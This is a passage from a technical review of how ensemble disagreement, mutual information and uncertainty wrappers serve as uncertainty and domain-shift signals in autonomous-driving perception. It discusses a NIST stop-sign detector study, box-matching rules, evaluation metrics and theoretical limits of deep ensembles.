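so the posterior is the same as the prior, and the plain average over the M networks is the exact predictive distribution. They prove that a prior of this kind gives the training data the highest possible probability, provided that the prior can take any form and every member fits the data as well as any network could.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such a prior is too strong because it leaves nothing to revise in light of the data. They also note that infinitely many priors satisfy the theorem, and that it doesn't identify which one gives the best uncertainty estimates. The theorem applies equally to M nearly identical networks and M very different ones. The proof therefore justifies the averaging but gives no reason to expect the networks to disagree in useful ways.

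Whichever side is right, engineers building a driving system have to measure how large the spread is in a new domain, because nothing in the recipe determines it.

### What "model-agnostic" can mean

A method is model-agnostic if it works whatever the model's design. Writers apply the word to methods that require very different kinds of access to the model:

| Access required | Restrictions on the model | Examples |
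|---|---|---|
| Train it M times | Almost any design | Deep ensemble |
| Alter its internals | Must contain, or accept, suitable layers | Monte Carlo dropout |
| Read its outputs | Any design, even a sealed product | Mixed ensemble, uncertainty wrapper |

A deep ensemble works with networks that have no dropout layers, but building one requires the training data, the training code and enough computing time for M training runs. Some ensembles need less computing time because their members share part of the work. Monte Carlo dropout requires only one trained network, but an engineer has to be able to switch off its units during use.

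A carmaker that buys a camera with built-in detection software may be unable to do either. It can still compare the camera's outputs with those of another supplier's model, using the two as a mixed ensemble (a set of models with different designs). It can also record how often the camera is wrong in different conditions, as an uncertainty wrapper does.

### Five detectors and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested a mixed ensemble on a simple task, stopping at a stop sign. They used five ready-made object detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. All five had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they shared a list of classes that included "stop sign". Most of the tests took place in CARLA, an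 open-source driving simulator.

For each image, the procedure is:

1. Run all five detectors and take each one's score for "stop sign".
2. Set any score below 0.20 to zero.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the five scores.

These steps don't require access to the detectors' internals. They are also easier here than on a busy street, where one would first have to match the boxes that different detectors draw around the same object.

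The researchers required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and to stay at or above it afterwards. They chose 0.75 for this scenario and don't present it as a general safety standard. They used the standard deviation to describe how much the detectors disagreed, not to decide whether the requirement was met.

In metres, the stopping distance is

s r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f)

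where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, this gives 25.84 m. The experiments used a limit of 25.55 m.

The first set contained 972 scenarios, one for each combination of three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios had more extreme weather and added obstacles such as trees and altered signs.

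In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the mean passed 0.75 well before the limit, and the spread narrowed as the car approached. Fog and a low sun worsened the results most of the weather settings. Experiment 117 had clear weather, but a parked ambulance covered part of the sign. The mean was almost zero at 25.55 m and didn't pass 0.75 until the car was less than 13.55 m away. The spread was wide from about 25 m to 10 m, probably because some detectors found the sign earlier than others. For example, if three detectors score 0.9 and two score zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44.

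The spread was a useful warning in that case, but it came too late for a comfortable stop. It also didn't show whether the scene was unlike the detectors' training data or the ambulance had hidden too much of the sign.

Experiment 438 shows a more serious weakness. The weather was again clear, but the researchers had changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture. From 43.55 m to 34.55 m, the mean was about 0.65 and the spread was wide. At 31.55 m, the mean fell to about 0.15 and the spread narrowed because the detectors had all stopped detecting the sign. The mean was still only 0.40 at the stopping distance and did not settle at a high value until about 8 m.

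This narrowing is partly arithmetic, because the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't be larger than μ(1 − μ), where μ is their mean. With a mean of 0.65 the standard deviation can be as high as 0.48, but with a mean of 0.15 it can't exceed 0.36, and with a mean of zero it must be zero. The cut-off at 0.20 adds to the effect by turning scores such as 0.19, 0.12 and 0.03 into zero, which removes any remaining disagreement between detectors that have nearly lost the object.

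The same thing happened on a real test car. At 25 mph, with a person standing in front of part of the sign, the mean was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 m, with almost no spread. The mean passed 0.75 only shortly before 13 m. In a run at 10 mph, the mean suddenly fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 m from the sign, but the spread rose sharply.

Vassilev and colleagues treat a low mean with a low spread as an indication of systemic failure. They could recognize the failure because they knew a stop sign was there. On a road without a stop sign, five good detectors would also produce a mean of zero and a spread of zero, so a vehicle couldn't use these numbers to distinguish the two situations. Every scenario involved a stop sign, so the study also doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms.

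The paper calls the standard deviation a "heuristic surrogate" for the detectors' unknown uncertainties. This caution seems right, particularly for detecting a change of domain. The detectors were trained on photographs, and CARLA's images aren't photorealistic, so even the clear-weather baseline was a shift from their training data. The detectors still agreed on the correct sign. The standard deviation therefore appears to reflect how hard the sign is to recognize more than how far the image is from the training domain.

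The limit of 25.55 m assumes a dry road. With a friction coefficient of 0.25 for wet asphalt, the same formula gives 50.72 m, so a detector could pass the test in rain and still find the sign too late.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the model as it is and estimates how likely its answer is to be wrong under the current conditions. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, have developed the approach over several years. In Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, "uncertainty" means the probability that the model's output is incorrect, whatever the cause. They separate three sources of error:

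- **Model fit** covers the limitations of the model itself, which ordinary testing can estimate.
- **Input quality** covers conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens that make errors more common even where the designers intended the model to work.
- **Scope compliance** covers the chance that the model is operating outside its intended conditions, for example when a classifier for German traffic signs is in use in another country.

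To build the input-quality part, engineers list the factors that might matter and find a way to measure each one, such as a rain sensor. They then run the model on many labelled images and record the factors and whether each answer was right. They use these records to train a decision tree, which sorts the images into groups with similar error rates using a series of simple questions such as "is the pedestrian more than 15 m away?" They then count the errors in each group on fresh data and calculate an upper limit for the error rate at a chosen level of confidence.

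The upper limit allows for small samples. If the model made no errors on a group of 300 fresh images, a standard binomial calculation gives a limit of about 1% at 95% confidence. With 30 images and no errors, the limit is 9.5%. In use, the wrapper measures the current factors, finds the matching group and combines its limit with the estimated chance that the model is out of scope.

A wrapper is easy to inspect because an engineer can read the questions in its tree. Gerber and colleagues also report an earlier comparison with deep ensembles, in which two members of the team found wrappers especially useful in poor conditions, such as when training data were limited.

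One drawback of a tree is that its boundaries are sharp, so pedestrians at 14.9 m and 15.1 m may fall into different groups and receive quite different estimates. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on pedestrian detection in CARLA. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising for estimate quality, but they take longer to run and are harder to interpret.

Scope compliance is the part closest to domain uncertainty. The scope model may check that the car's GPS position is inside a permitted area, or it may measure how similar the current data are to the development data. It only covers the factors that the designers chose to include. For example, a GPS check can detect that the car has crossed a border, but not that a city has introduced a new style of road marking. The statistical limits also hold only for conditions that the calibration data represent.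 Disagreement between models, however, may respond to a change that the designers did not include.

Wrappers can also use disagreement. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies one to a traffic-sign classifier that receives several successive images of the same sign. The wrapper takes into account how many different answers the classifier has given so far and what share of all its answers match the current combined answer. This needs only one sealed model, because the model's outputs at different moments take the place of an ensemble.

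Estimates from several images are hard to combine. If each of three answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong, but only if the errors are independent, and they may not be, since a dirty lens, for example, affects every image. Groß and colleagues consider two other simple rules, but taking the lowest estimate tends to be overconfident, and taking the highest may be so cautious that the system becomes unusable. The same problem arises when combining estimates from several models that process the same image.

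### What does a mixed ensemble's spread mean?

The members of a deep ensemble share the same design and training data, so their differences come from the randomness of training. Building the members differently also changes what their disagreement means.

*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) studied a small change of this kind in medical imaging. Researchers in that field often train five networks by cross-validation, each on a different 80% of the data, and use them as an ensemble. Two of these networks may disagree about a rare structure merely because one had no example of it in its training data. Of ten published studies in the paper's survey that claimed to use deep ensembles, seven had used cross-validation instead.

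Kirscher and colleagues compared true deep ensembles with cross-validation ensembles on three datasets. Accuracy was similar, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated. On retinal images, for example, the calibration error was 0.179 for the deep ensemble and 0.199 for the cross-validation ensemble. On two of the datasets, the cross-validation ensembles were better at showing where human experts disagreed. Neither kind was consistently better on images from new sites or patient groups.

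The members of a mixed ensemble differ in many more ways. Suppose that two detectors both find every stop sign on familiar roads, but one typically gives a score of 0.95 and the other 0.65. The standard deviation is 0.15 on every image because the detectors use different scales, so it contains no information about the domain.

Differences in skill have a similar effect. If one of five detectors can't recognize signs more than 40 m away, the members will disagree about every sign beyond that distance, even on a clear day. Replacing that detector with a better one would reduce the spread even if nothing on the road changed. This makes the spread hard to interpret as Bayesian epistemic uncertainty. The members aren't samples from one posterior, and their equal weights don't reflect how well each one fits the data.

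The number of models can also overstate how independent they are. In the NIST study, DETR50 and DETR101 are two versions of one design with different feature-extraction networks, and YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 belong to the same family. All five detectors learned from COCO. Their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement among five detectors with unrelated designs and training data.

Engineers can correct for some of this without access to the models' internals. They can calibrate each detector on held-out images, so that detections scored 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. This puts the scores on a common scale but doesn't make the detectors equally good. Engineers can also record the normal spread for each kind of object and distance in the home domain and look for increases above it. In the two-detector example, a spread of 0.15 would then count as normal, and only a higher value would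 suggest that something had changed.

An ensemble can also give more weight to the models that are more certain. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained networks of the same design to use different cues from the same image, such as its edges, a greyscale copy or a blurred copy. A change in brightness might distort the colours but leave the edges almost intact. Each network predicts a value, such as depth, and a standard deviation σ for it, and its weight in the average is proportional to 1/σ². If two networks predict standard deviations of 1 m and 3 m, they receive weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

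This only works if a network also outputs a high σ when it is wrong. Yeo and colleagues found that networks often did not do this on distorted images, and that the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble also did not rise as its predictions got worse. They therefore trained each network further on images with added noise and blur, so that it would output a higher σ when its errors were larger. The improvement carried over to kinds of distortion not used in this training, although their main tests were on indoor scenes rather than roads.

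That extra training isn't possible with a sealed detector, but an engineer could add artificial fog or noise to labelled recordings, run them through each detector and check whether its scores fall when it starts to make mistakes. A detector whose scores stay high when it makes mistakes should count less in the average.

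## How is disagreement between models measured?

To use the disagreement between ensemble members or posterior samples, a driving system has to turn it into a number. For classification, the usual method splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into the average uncertainty of each member's or sample's own prediction and the disagreement between those predictions.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

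H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class is equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit.

Let pₘ be the prediction of member m and p̄ the average over all M members. The predictive entropy is H(p̄). Since p̄ is an average, we can write it as

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ p̄(k)

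Adding and subtracting log₂ pₘ(k) inside the sum gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The first term is the average entropy of the members' predictions, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It is called mutual information because, if one of the members were the right model, it would measure how much the true label reveals, on average, about which one.

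Here are three results for four members and two classes, road and sidewalk:

| Probability of "road" from each member | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two rows correspond to the earlier smudge and patch of snow, and only the mutual information distinguishes them. Four members that make the same confident mistake would produce the third row.

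Real members rarely split so neatly. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes five networks that gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that a bird had grey legs. Their mutual information is 0.68 bits. The paper gives 0.47 because it uses natural logarithms, so published values should be compared only after checking their units. Mutual information also can't exceed log₂ M bits for M members, so two members can reach at most 1 bit and four members 2 bits, however many classes there are.

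### Splitting the variance

For depth and box coordinates, variance takes the place of entropy. Suppose that each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The average of y² over the whole ensemble is (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²), and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ leaves the same split as for deep ensembles:

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

If the members output only a single number each, the second term, their disagreement, is all there is.

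For a box, the same formula applies to each coordinate. If four members put the left edge of a car at pixels 198, 200, 202 and 240, each with a variance of 9, the mean is 210, the disagreement is 302 and the total variance is 311. Without the fourth member, the disagreement would be only about 2.7.

Gustafsson and colleagues replace the members' separate distributions with a single Gaussian that has this total variance. This is convenient but can mislead. In the earlier example, where two networks estimated a car's distance as 30 m and 40 m, the Gaussian is centred on 35 m, a distance to which both networks gave low probability.

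### Matching boxes

In segmentation, every ensemble member labels the same pixels, so their predictions can be compared pixel by pixel. Detectors output lists of boxes that may differ in length and order, so the system must first match the boxes that refer to the same object.

Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, compared ways of doing this. They ran a detector with dropout 20 times on each image. The procedure with the most useful uncertainty scores was simple:

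1. Take the boxes one at a time.
2. Compare each box with the existing groups that have the same class label, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
3. Add the box to the best-matching group if the IoU is at least 0.95. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. Drop any group with only one box, and average the boxes and class scores in each of the others.

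The entropy of the averaged class scores measures uncertainty about an object's class, and the total variance of the coordinates measures uncertainty about its position. Both are needed because a detector can classify an object confidently while its estimate of the object's extent remains uncertain, for example when a truck door hides part of a person (Yang, Popović and colleagues, *GroupEnsemble*, 2026).

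The choice of matching rule changed mAP by up to 5.3 points, and some rules made the detector less accurate than it was without dropout. Rules that used only overlap could merge two nearby objects, which then looked like disagreement about one object. Requiring the same label can hide real disagreement. If ten passes label a box "cyclist" and ten label it "pedestrian", the rule makes two groups, and neither score reflects the conflict.

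Combining detectors of different designs also requires choosing which box to report. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2021) groups the boxes from two such detectors by overlap and keeps the most confident box in each group instead of averaging them.

A member that finds nothing is also evidence, and an average over the boxes that do exist would leave it out. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, deal with this in an ensemble of lidar detectors. They compute two scores for each matched object:

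- The **spatial indicator** is 1 minus the average IoU over all pairs of boxes in the group.
- The **existence indicator** is 1 minus the average confidence over all members, where a member without a box counts as zero.

If three of four members each find a car with a confidence of 0.9 and the fourth misses it, the existence indicator is 1 − 2.7/4 = 0.325. Leaving out the fourth member would give 0.1. However, four members that all find the car with a confidence of 0.675 also give 0.325, so this indicator doesn't distinguish disagreement from lower confidence shared by all members.

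Patel and Jung require boxes from at least three members, and Miller and colleagues require at least two. These rules remove many false detections, but an object that only one member finds never receives a score, even though the members disagree about it more than about most objects. Comparing the members before they produce their final boxes can avoid this problem. Many detectors start from a fixed grid of candidate boxes, or anchors, and give each one an "objectness" score. *AdROD* (2026), a defence against deliberate attacks on detectors, computes the variance of this score across the members at each anchor. This method doesn't require matching boxes between members, but the members must share the same grid, and the engineer needs access to their internals.

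### One score per image

A shift alarm applies to the whole scene, so the system has to combine about two million pixel scores into one. The default is to take the mean. If the mutual information is 0.02 across an ordinary street and 0.9 on a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing who fills 1% of the image, the mean is 0.029. A harmless rise to 0.03 across the whole image would give a higher score.

Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared the mean with other ways of combining pixel scores:

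- **Patch maximum:** average the scores inside a small window, slide it over the image and keep the highest result. This finds compact regions, but someone has to choose the window size.
- **Top share:** average only the most uncertain pixels, such as the top 5%. If the dangerous region is smaller than that share, ordinary pixels dilute it.
- **Above a threshold:** average only the pixels above a fixed value. This can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.7, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65 score 0.9. If both rise by 0.1, the second one now counts and the score drops to 0.875.
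- **Class average:** average the pixels of each predicted class, then average over the classes. A few pedestrian pixels then count as much as a large area of road, unless the network has labelled the pedestrian as road.
- **Spatial mass ratio:** calculate what fraction of the total uncertainty lies in clusters, along edges or in patches of mixed values. This describes the pattern of the uncertainty instead of its amount.

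GMM-All combines several of these scores. It fits a probability distribution to the scores of familiar images and measures how improbable a new image's scores are, so it needs a large, representative set of familiar images.

The methods were tested on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, mostly medical, with Monte Carlo dropout used for the main results. On six of the ten pairs, the plain mean was close to guessing at telling familiar data from unfamiliar. No method was best on every pair, but class averages and GMM-All did best overall.

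The one driving test was an exception. The network was trained on images from the video game GTA, and the unfamiliar images were real streets from Cityscapes. The plain mean was competitive in this test because uncertainty rose over much of the image. The share of uncertainty along edges was an even stronger signal because the uncertainty maps of real streets were blurrier. So the mean may be good enough when the whole scene changes, as with a new city or camera, but not for detecting a single strange object.

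Averaging disagreement scores over the boxes in an image can hide one doubtful pedestrian among twenty clear cars. Taking the highest score avoids this, but busy streets then tend to score higher simply because they contain more boxes. If every ensemble member misses every object, there are no scores to combine.

### Objections to mutual information

The entropy split is still the most common entropy-based approach, according to *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that the aleatoric and epistemic parts don't measure what their names suggest.

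Their main objection is that mutual information measures conflict instead of ignorance. A model that knows nothing about a two-class problem finds every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible. One would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible, but the formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. The maximum of 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty goes to a model that knows a good deal more, having narrowed the probability to either 0 or 1, with both equally plausible.

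The same thing happens with four members. If their probabilities are spread evenly at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the mutual information is only 0.25 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for the two opposed pairs in the table.

A second objection is that the aleatoric part depends on what the model knows. It averages the noise estimates of members that may all be wrong, so it is unreliable when epistemic uncertainty is high. Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they are measured on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the data are noisy.

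The same kind of input can look like noise with one method and like unfamiliarity with another. In one experiment, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were then shown irregular polygons. A Laplace approximation put almost all of the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part, while a deep ensemble of ten networks divided it between the epistemic and aleatoric parts.

The objections matter less for a shift alarm than for a system that relies on the exact split. An alarm needs scores to be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and a flawed measure of ignorance may still provide that. Whether it does depends on how the members behave in a new domain, which the next section covers.

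### Other disagreement scores

Mutual information can miss differences between models, partly because the softmax function maps large logits to nearly equal probabilities. For example, if there are two classes and four models give "road" logits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 and the other class a logit of zero, their probabilities for "road" are all between 0.98 and 1. The mutual information is almost zero, although the largest logit is four times the smallest.

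Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, therefore compares the logits directly. For each posterior sample, take the logit zₘ of the class that the averaged prediction favours, and replace it with a tiny positive number if it isn't positive. Then compute

wₘ = zₘ / Σⱼ zⱼ and D = 1 / Σₘ wₘ²

D equals M when all the logits are the same and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates, so a low value means strong disagreement. For the four logits above, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and D is 3.33 out of a possible 4.

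Raina tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 samples from a mean-field posterior. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, AUROC was 96.8%, compared with 94.8% for mutual information. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted was 16.1%, compared with 33.6% for mutual information. Results were mixed in comparison with plain predictive entropy.

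The photographs were small, and 500 passes per image would be far too many for a car. Using the score on a deep ensemble is also a problem. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits doesn't change its probabilities, so separately trained networks could have different logits but predict the same probabilities. This probably affects samples around one trained solution less.

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, look only at the two leading classes. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be their average probabilities, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations across members. The score is

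U = 1 − p̄₁ (1 − e^(−r)), where r = (p̄₁ − p̄₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 and both standard deviations are 0.05, U is 0.10. If the standard deviations are 0.2, U rises to 0.22. The idea is that a decision depends on whether the first choice is reliably ahead of the second, and disagreement about distant classes is irrelevant.

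For five-network deep ensembles, the score ranked CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order as mutual information, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was 0.77. Gillis and colleagues consider this difference intentional, but they warn that the score is poorly suited to shifts that appear mainly among the lower-ranked classes.

The first two rows of the table show a more basic limitation for domain uncertainty. U is 1 whether four members all give 0.5 or split into two opposed pairs, because in both cases the leading classes are tied and r is zero. The score can therefore indicate whether to trust a prediction, but it can't distinguish a smudge from snow because it doesn't separate shared uncertainty from disagreement.

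### Testing the scores

Researchers use several measures to judge an uncertainty score, and each answers a different question:

| Measure | Question | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Are predictions with 80% confidence right 80% of the time? | 0 |
| Area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) | Do the most uncertain predictions have the largest errors? | 0 |
| AUROC | Does a wrong or unfamiliar case usually score higher than a correct or familiar one? | 100% |
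| Rank correlation | Do uncertainty and error rise together? | 1 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and weighting each bin's gap by its number of predictions. For example, if one bin has 600 pixels with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and another has 400 pixels with 70% average confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. For depth, Gustafsson and colleagues instead check whether intervals that should contain the true distance 80% of the time do so, and repeat this for 100 different percentages.

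The **AUSE** is the area between two curves that show the error of the remaining predictions as others are removed step by step. In one curve, the most uncertain predictions are removed first. The other uses a perfect ordering, in which the predictions with the largest errors are removed first.

**AUROC** can measure how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, or familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The result also depends heavily on the test set. With their best matching rule, Miller and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.4% when the false detections came from underwater scenes and 90.0% when they came from everyday photographs of unknown objects. A test with very strange images can therefore overstate the performance of a detector meant for ordinary streets.

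**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, ranks the same cases by uncertainty and by error, then compares the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the study of bird images, the correlation between uncertainty and correctness was between −0.46 and −0.48, which is negative because correct answers had lower uncertainty.

An uncertainty score can do well on one measure and badly on another. A network that gives 70% confidence to every pixel and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish errors from correct predictions. Dividing every uncertainty by ten makes the stated error margins far too narrow but leaves the AUSE, AUROC and rank correlation unchanged, because all three depend only on the order of the uncertainties.

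In real tests, the results also depend on the metric or task used for evaluation. When Gustafsson and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate depth, more passes improved the AUSE but steadily worsened calibration. In Raina's test with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, logit disagreement and mutual information both had an AUROC of 89.8%, but at the 95% setting mutual information missed 53.5% of the unfamiliar images and logit disagreement missed 44.4%. Guarino and colleagues found that averaging above a threshold came last at detecting unfamiliar images but was good at detecting badly segmented images on some datasets.

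The most relevant case for driving comes from Patel and Jung. Using clear-weather data, they chose an uncertainty threshold that kept the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit, then applied it unchanged in rain. In rain the share exceeded the limit, although the AUROC had not fallen. This can happen if the scores of correct and wrong detections shift together, which preserves their order but changes which ones fall below a fixed threshold. Patel and Jung treated each lidar frame as independent. When they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show whether the threshold still met the limit.

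## Why would models disagree in a new domain, and when do they not?

The case for using disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar domain rests on three premises:

1. Near the training data, all plausible models make similar predictions, because a model that predicted something else would fit the data badly.
2. Far from the training data, models can make very different predictions and still fit the data equally well.
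3. The method of producing the models, whether by random starts or by sampling from a posterior, does produce some of these different models.

If all three premises hold, models that agree on a summer street will disagree on a snowy one. The first premise is fairly safe for networks that fit their training data well, but the other two can fail.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a simple case in which the second premise fails. Suppose only two models, g and h, are possible, and their predictions differ for every input. A little training data rules out h, leaving only g, so there is no disagreement about any input, however unfamiliar. Neural networks are far more flexible, which makes the second premise more plausible for them. Whether the third premise holds depends on how they are trained.

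### A model with two weights

A very small model is enough to show both success and failure. Let the prediction be

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let the training set contain a single example, x = (1, 0) with the answer y = 1. The second input, x₂, could stand for a feature that never occurs in the training data, such as snow. The squared error is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂. Gradient descent therefore brings w₁ to 1 in every member of an ensemble and leaves w₂ at its random starting value.

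| Input | Each member's prediction | Do the members disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| (1, 1) | 1 + w₂ | Yes |
| (2, 0) | 2 | No |

If three members start with w₂ at −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, they predict 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5 at (1, 1). Their disagreement correctly signals the new feature. The input (2, 0) is also outside the training data, because x₁ is twice as large as before, but all three members predict 2 there. If the true answer is still 1, they are all wrong and still agree perfectly. They agree because they share a linear formula that allows only one prediction at this input once w₁ is known.

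Weight decay removes even the useful disagreement. With a penalty of 0.01 (w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, every member ends up with w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0, so they all predict 0.99 at (1, 1). A Bayesian posterior with the corresponding prior would still include many values of w₂, whereas each ensemble member is only the peak of that posterior.

### What sets the size of the spread?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, worked out the general formula for linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit noiseless data exactly. If the starting weights are random with standard deviation α, and there is no weight decay, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is

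α² ‖P_N x‖²

Here P_N x is the part of x orthogonal to every training input. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training does not change the part of the starting weights orthogonal to those inputs. In the two-weight model, P_N x is (0, 1) for the input (1, 1), which gives a variance of α². For the input (2, 0), both P_N x and the variance are zero.

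Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ gives a variance of τ² ‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value, because engineers usually choose α to make training work well, not to match a prior. Young tested the ensemble formula on ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the Bayesian variance only when α equalled τ.

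This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the actual amount of epistemic uncertainty, but less serious for a shift alarm. Because α scales every variance by the same factor, engineers can compensate by adjusting the alarm's threshold, as they can with a badly chosen dropout rate. A bigger problem for an alarm is that the formula gives zero for inputs like (2, 0), whatever the value of α.

Deep networks are not linear, and most are trained with weight decay, so the formula can only be a rough guide to them. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a somewhat closer approximation, random-feature models, which are networks in which only the last layer learns. If such models have more features than training examples, the average prediction of an infinite ensemble equals the prediction of one infinitely wide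 model. The ensemble's variance is then the average squared difference between one member's prediction and the wide model's, so it measures how much the prediction would change with a larger network. This variance is proportional to a Bayesian variance if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, but Dern and colleagues found that the two could differ substantially with ReLU features.

If this also holds for deep networks, disagreement should shrink as networks get wider. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this in ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Wider networks had lower mutual information on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, although their accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for telling the two apart still rose slightly, so lower disagreement isn't necessarily a worse signal. Kirsch notes that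 another team found a significant decline in the same kind of test on CIFAR-10. In either case, a threshold chosen for one ensemble may not suit an ensemble of wider networks.

### When more data do not help

Young gives a counterexample to a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. All the training examples come from region A, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In region B, the label is decided by a hidden bit J, which has nothing to do with A.

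The uncertainty about a label in B is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew J would also know the label. A million more examples from A would leave it at 1 bit, but a single example from B would remove it. Similarly, if a road marking could mean either of two things in a country where a carmaker has made no recordings, more recordings from its home country would not show which meaning is correct.

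Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce to zero and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Domain uncertainty often belongs to the second part, so an alarm should prompt engineers to collect different data, not just more of the same. Additional data from the training domain can even increase the uncertainty. In a Gaussian-process version of the example, epistemic uncertainty about a point outside the training region rose by about a quarter as the number of training examples increased from 2 to 32.

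These results assume that the training domain contains no information about the hidden quantity. Real domains usually overlap, and a network probably learns something about winter from wet autumn streets. But a small overlap helps little when the dataset is small. If one image in 100,000 shows snow, a set of 10,000 images will probably contain none.

Disagreement can also disappear while the epistemic uncertainty remains. Suppose networks learn from many repetitions of the two-region problem, each with a new hidden bit. The best prediction for B is then 50% for each label, and every well-trained network converges on it. In a version with some label noise, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits, but the mutual information of an eight-member ensemble fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The entropy split would count the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric. General-purpose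 predictors that learn from many datasets are typically trained this way. Young considers the linear case closer to a deep ensemble trained once on one dataset.

### The frequentist defence

Deep ensembles do have a theoretical defence that doesn't require treating their members as samples from a posterior. A frequentist asks how much a result would vary if one repeated the data collection and the training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, used the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate this repetition:

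1. Give every training example a random weight, so that some examples count more than others.
2. Train a network on the weighted data.
3. Repeat with new random weights, and calculate the mutual information of all the networks' predictions.

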